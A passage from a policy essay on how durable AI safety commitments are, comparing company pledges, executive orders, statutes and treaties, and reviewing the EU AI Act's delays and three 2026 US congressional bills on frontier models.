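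To test this objection, we can extend the example by leaving out the initial cost and assuming that half of all rules are good ones that return 4 a year, while the other half are mistakes that cost 4 a year. If officials reverse both kinds at the same rate, the gains and losses cancel out, whether that rate is 10 percent or 50, so faster reversal helps only if it is aimed at the mistakes. If officials reverse mistakes at 50 percent and good rules at only 10, the average rule is worth (12.4 − 3.75) ÷ 2, or about 4.3.

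On this test, the reversals of 2026 were mixed. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic after weeks of technical talks and a new filter, so it was at least partly responding to evidence. The May postponement followed a phone call, and no one reported a new finding about models overnight. Sacks may have been right that 90 days was too long. But when officials give no reasons, other companies cannot tell whether the officials corrected an error or did someone a favour, and have to assume that the next rule could be reversed just as easily.

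Some mistakes also continue to have effects after officials decide to correct them. Lowande and Poznansky's point about sold land applies to chips as well. Commerce could stop approving H200 sales tomorrow, but the chips already in Chinese data centres would still be used to train models.

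## What makes a safety commitment last

A developer that builds a secure testing site to meet a government rule loses money if the rule disappears within a year. It has more reason to build if the rule is a durable commitment, one that would survive a change of official, leader, mood or commercial interest. Company policies, signed pledges, executive orders and laws all contain promises about frontier models, but some are much easier to withdraw than others.

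### Why a free hand weakens a promise

A ruler who can break any promise has trouble making one that people believe. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe this problem in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late, and in 1672 Charles II stopped most payments on the Crown's debts. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Because the king could no longer default as easily, the Crown could borrow more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new loans fell.

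Other historians doubt that lenders changed their minds so quickly. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. A new AI law might also need years of steady enforcement before developers planned around it.

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, studied telephone companies in five countries. Once a telephone company has laid its cables, it cannot dig them up and leave, so a government can win votes by forcing its prices below cost. They found that investors would accept very different kinds of regulation as long as three restraints were in place. The law had to limit what the regulator could decide, something had to stop the government from easily changing that law, and courts or similar bodies had to enforce both limits. Jamaica wrote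 a guaranteed rate of return into the company's licence. Britain gave its regulator more freedom, but the regulator could not change a licence against the company's wishes without going to the competition authority.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 lacks all three, because it leaves agencies' other powers untouched, the president can rewrite it alone, and no company can enforce it in court.

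The comparison with telephones is limited because Levy and Spiller focused on protecting investors from the government. A safety commitment also has to protect the public when a developer and an official both want to drop a safeguard, and neither would go to court to keep it.

### Procedures and agencies that outlast their makers

Legislators cannot supervise every decision an agency makes. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) argued that legislators use procedures to control agencies instead. An agency that must announce a plan, take comments and answer them cannot surprise anyone, and groups the plan would hurt have time to complain to Congress. On this view, public comment is useful even if the agency ignores every comment, because it warns people who can apply pressure elsewhere.

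Procedures also favour some groups over others, and McCubbins and colleagues thought that legislators intended this. For example, a US drug company must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas for decades the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical already on sale was dangerous before restricting it. An AI law that puts the burden of proof on developers will stop more models than one that puts it on officials, even if both define danger identically.

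Federal agencies are terminated more often than their reputation implies. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 percent of the agencies created since 1946 had been terminated by 1997, often after political control changed hands. In later work he found that agencies with more insulation from the president, such as those run by commissions whose members serve fixed terms, lasted longer. Selection may explain part of that difference, since Congress probably insulates the agencies it most wants to keep.

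*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, compares two bodies that investigate accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board is established by statute and has survived about sixty years of administrations from both parties. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration modelled on it in 2022, was established only by executive order. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the cyber board by memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating a major breach of telephone networks. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has a similar legal basis to the cyber board.

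Congress can't insulate agencies from presidents as well as it could when Lewis collected his data. According to the same essay, the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. Congress can still write an agency's duties into law, but a president can now more easily replace the people who carry them out.

### How companies have kept their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect the weights of unreleased models, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

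Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

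The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, and each scored at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some of the signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to guard. High scores are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising to. The study is better evidence of how much outsiders can verify than of whether companies kept their promises. Well over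 a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the average company had promised.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them, and much of the wording was too vague to show what would count as keeping them. They recommend that each company make precise promises suited to its role and later report publicly on what it did, for example after six months. The September accord now has dates, but its signatories have not promised such a report.

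In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below those thresholds. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in spring 2025. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on time, then missed its own May deadline for the final version by about three months.

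The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and have kept changing them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered some sophisticated attacks by insiders.

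Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional promise, in place since 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version also added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. By contrast, Google expanded its framework in September 2025 to cover the risk of harmful manipulation.

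OpenAI and Anthropic both justified loosening their promises by saying, in essence, that rivals had made no such promise or might not keep it. This argument has some force, because the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on. A promise that openly depends on competitors may also be more honest than an absolute one that the company would break under pressure. But a conditional promise gives each company a reason to watch for the first sign that others are weakening theirs, and a rule that binds all of them would remove that reason.

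In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for the government to set the standards and make independent audits compulsory. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

### Seven instruments compared

The table compares the main ways to make a commitment about frontier models in the United States. Individual cases vary, especially for contracts and treaties.

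| Instrument | Who can undo it | How fast | Who checks | What a breach costs | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Same day | Its own staff, or reviewers it hires | Reputation | Regulators or investors, if the company misled them |
| Signed accord | Any signatory, for itself | Same day | Whoever the text names | Reputation and officials' goodwill | Nobody, for the breach itself |
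| Contract | Both parties, or one if the terms allow | Days to months | The other party | Damages or lost business | Usually only the parties |
| Executive order | The president | Same day | White House and agencies | For officials, their jobs; for companies, only what other laws provide | People harmed when an agency carries it out |
| Agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Often more than a year | The agency | Fines set by statute | The agency, and people the rule harms |
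| Statute | Congress and the president, or a court | Months to years | The agency or officials it names | Fines, court orders, sometimes prison | The government, and others if the statute lets them |
| Treaty | In practice, the president | Often six months to a year | Other countries or an international body | Retaliation or lost trust | Usually only governments |

Treaties are less durable than many people would expect. The Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve one, but presidents have left treaties on their own. In 2019 Trump withdrew from a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles after giving six months' notice, without a Senate vote. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the Biden administration signed in 2024, contains general principles and lets each country choose how to apply them to private companies.

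A contract can be stricter than a law, but it protects only the people who signed it. Anthropic's two prohibitions were terms of its contract with the Pentagon, and they lasted until the Pentagon no longer wanted them. Americans worried about surveillance had not signed the contract, so they had no right to object.

A fine in a statute also has little effect if the only official who can collect it prefers not to. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in Congress in July 2026 would address this by adding more enforcers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million for each day of a violation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer would then need to be on good terms with many officials from both parties to avoid a case.

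That protection is weaker if the US attorney general sues over the same violation, because the state's case must then wait. The state can resume if a court dismisses the federal case without deciding it, but a federal attorney general who wanted to help a company could delay the state's case by suing and then proceeding slowly.

### How Europe's statute bent

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive AI statute that any large economy has passed. It became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

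Another part of the act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Those rules were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies published a letter asking for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered the next day that there would be no pause or grace period. That November the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for most of these uses, explaining that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a delay in May 2026.

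Pressure from companies can change a statute, and it changed this one before its rules on high-risk uses had ever applied. Companies that had prepared early spent money that slower competitors saved, so they may be less eager to prepare next time. But the missing standards were a real problem, because rules that nobody knew how to meet would have been hard to enforce.

The EU's decision to delay was slower and more public than US decisions in 2026. About ten months passed between the companies' letter and the agreement. The Commission published its proposal and its reasons, opponents had time to organise, and Parliament voted on its position in public. The duties on the most powerful models stayed in force. Private lobbying probably influenced the result, but a single phone call could not have produced it.

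### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, such as those in California and New York. Senator Adam Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

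| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Developers need approval before release | The government sets standards that models must meet |
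| Main choice left to officials | Whether to block a model | Whether to approve each model | What the standards are, whether a model is too dangerous, and how fast capabilities may grow |

The SAFE AI Act, the strictest proposal, therefore also gives officials the most discretion. CAISI could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. That is a lot of power for an agency whose head a commerce secretary can replace. The sponsors say the bill combines strong oversight with due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). How far it limits favouritism will depend on whether officials must publish the standards and apply them to every developer.

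The MONITOR Act would write into law something like the current informal approval of releases. If it had been in force in June, any refusal by officials would have been a formal decision that OpenAI could appeal. But every developer would need a licence several times a year, so companies would have even more reason to cultivate the officials who grant them.

The FRONTIER Act moves many judgements to private verifiers, though it seems to leave officials less to decide. In the July version, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would choose and pay a verifier licensed by Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent verifiers could easily disagree about this. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the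 verifiers were still independent of the industry.

Under the July bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the secretary would not have to act. The bill put a new under secretary in charge, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and it gave the office no money.

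The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, audits and incident reports. The sponsors presented this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But if a court had struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules could have remained, leaving the public with less protection than before. All three proposals now leave state laws in place, so weakening the rules takes decisions by several governments.

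None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The case for discretion

Supporters of official discretion can first point out that detailed rules quickly go out of date. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let officials raise that number but not lower it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill but objects that better algorithms could give a smaller model the same abilities, and the law would not cover it. He thinks Congress should not write today's technical standards into statute. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verifiers, said that AI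 "moves faster than any law can keep up with," in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, developers would release about 36 more models before those measures took effect.

Some evidence also has to stay secret. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign government is using a model to plan an attack, publishing the reason for restricting the model could reveal how the agency found out. A company cannot fully answer evidence it has not seen, so even a fair official may look arbitrary.

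The most serious objection is that companies can capture a statute too, and a captured statute is hard to remove. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and might prevent stronger regulation later. His article is an opinion piece, and a company may reasonably propose the law it thinks Congress can pass, but the risk he describes is real. A bad phone call affects one decision, which the next official can reverse. A bad law passed under industry pressure would be as hard to repeal as a good one, because repeal requires many approvals.

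Together these arguments make a good case for letting officials act quickly, adjust technical details and keep some evidence secret, but a much weaker case for decisions with no time limit, no stated reasons and no record of who asked for them. Even the problem of capture is a reason to keep records, because a company can capture an official in private more easily than it can capture a legislature that has to vote.

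### Fast decisions that leave a record

#### Powers that expire

American emergency law shows how a temporary power can last for decades when it is hard to end. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency but doesn't define one. Congress meant to be able to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, but because of a 1983 Supreme Court decision, the president can veto such a vote. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that these declarations are nearly impossible to end without the president's cooperation. For more than four decades, presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

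The power would be safer if it lapsed unless someone acted to keep it. One U.S. House bill would limit an emergency declaration to 20 days on which Congress is in session. The president could still act immediately, but would need a good reason ready within weeks.

The July FRONTIER Act applied the same idea to frontier models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, under an order that would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. The expiry date helps only if renewal takes real work, because an official who could copy the previous finding could keep renewing the order indefinitely.

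#### Written reasons and a deadline for review

Every order under the July bill would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

These rules might not have brought Anthropic's models back sooner after the June shutdown. The controls lasted 18 days, and a provisional order could have lasted 45. But the bill defined catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It seems doubtful that Amazon's jailbreak met that test. If Commerce had issued an order anyway, Anthropic would have known on the first day what it had to do to end it.

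The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But a future secretary could argue that the limits did not apply to an order based on the danger that models would reach foreign military intelligence, the reason Commerce gave in its June letter. A stronger clause would cover any order that stops the general release of a model, whatever reason the official gives.

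Officials can give written reasons even when the evidence is secret, by publishing a short statement and putting the rest in a classified annex for judges and congressional committees. US courts already read classified evidence in private in some national security cases. A company that cannot see that evidence is at a disadvantage, but someone outside the department has at least examined it.

#### Registers of officials' meetings

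Since 2014, the European Commission has required its commissioners, their close advisers and its heads of department to publish their meetings with lobbyists. They must normally publish the date, organisation and subject of each meeting within two weeks. In 2025 the Commission extended this duty to all its managers. These officials may generally meet only organisations that have joined a public register, which shows roughly how much each organisation spends on lobbying.

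British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually every three months. In 2025 The Guardian found in these lists that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had dined with OpenAI's Sam Altman in March and April. In July Kyle signed an agreement with OpenAI on using AI in public services. The entries do not show that the dinners led to the agreement, but they allowed reporters to confirm the dinners without relying on an anonymous source.

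Both systems miss the kind of contact that mattered most in Washington in 2026. The Commission's rules leave out spontaneous and purely social encounters, so an official might not have to record a conversation with the person in the next seat at a state dinner. British lists mainly cover meetings and often describe them in only a few words. In 2020 David Cameron, a former prime minister, sent ministers and officials many text messages on behalf of Greensill Capital, a finance company that employed him. The public learned of them from journalists and a parliamentary inquiry. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, exchanged texts with the chief executive of Pfizer while the EU was buying vaccines. In May 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had not given a credible explanation for failing to produce those texts.

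The United States already has a stricter rule for White House review of draft regulations. A 1993 executive order requires officials to disclose telephone calls with outsiders as well as meetings. Congress could apply the same duty to any order, letter or request that limits a frontier model. The official who signed it would list everyone outside government who had contacted the department or the White House about the model in the previous 30 days, with the date and subject of each contact.

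Publishing the list immediately could discourage a company from reporting a dangerous flaw, or alert attackers that one exists. A delay of a month or two would reduce both risks, and a congressional committee could see the list in the meantime. An official could still leave out a call, but that would be a false statement in a formal record, which is much riskier than not mentioning the call. For the June shutdown, such a list would have settled the conflicting accounts of Andy Jassy's call and shown which other companies contacted officials before the letter went out.
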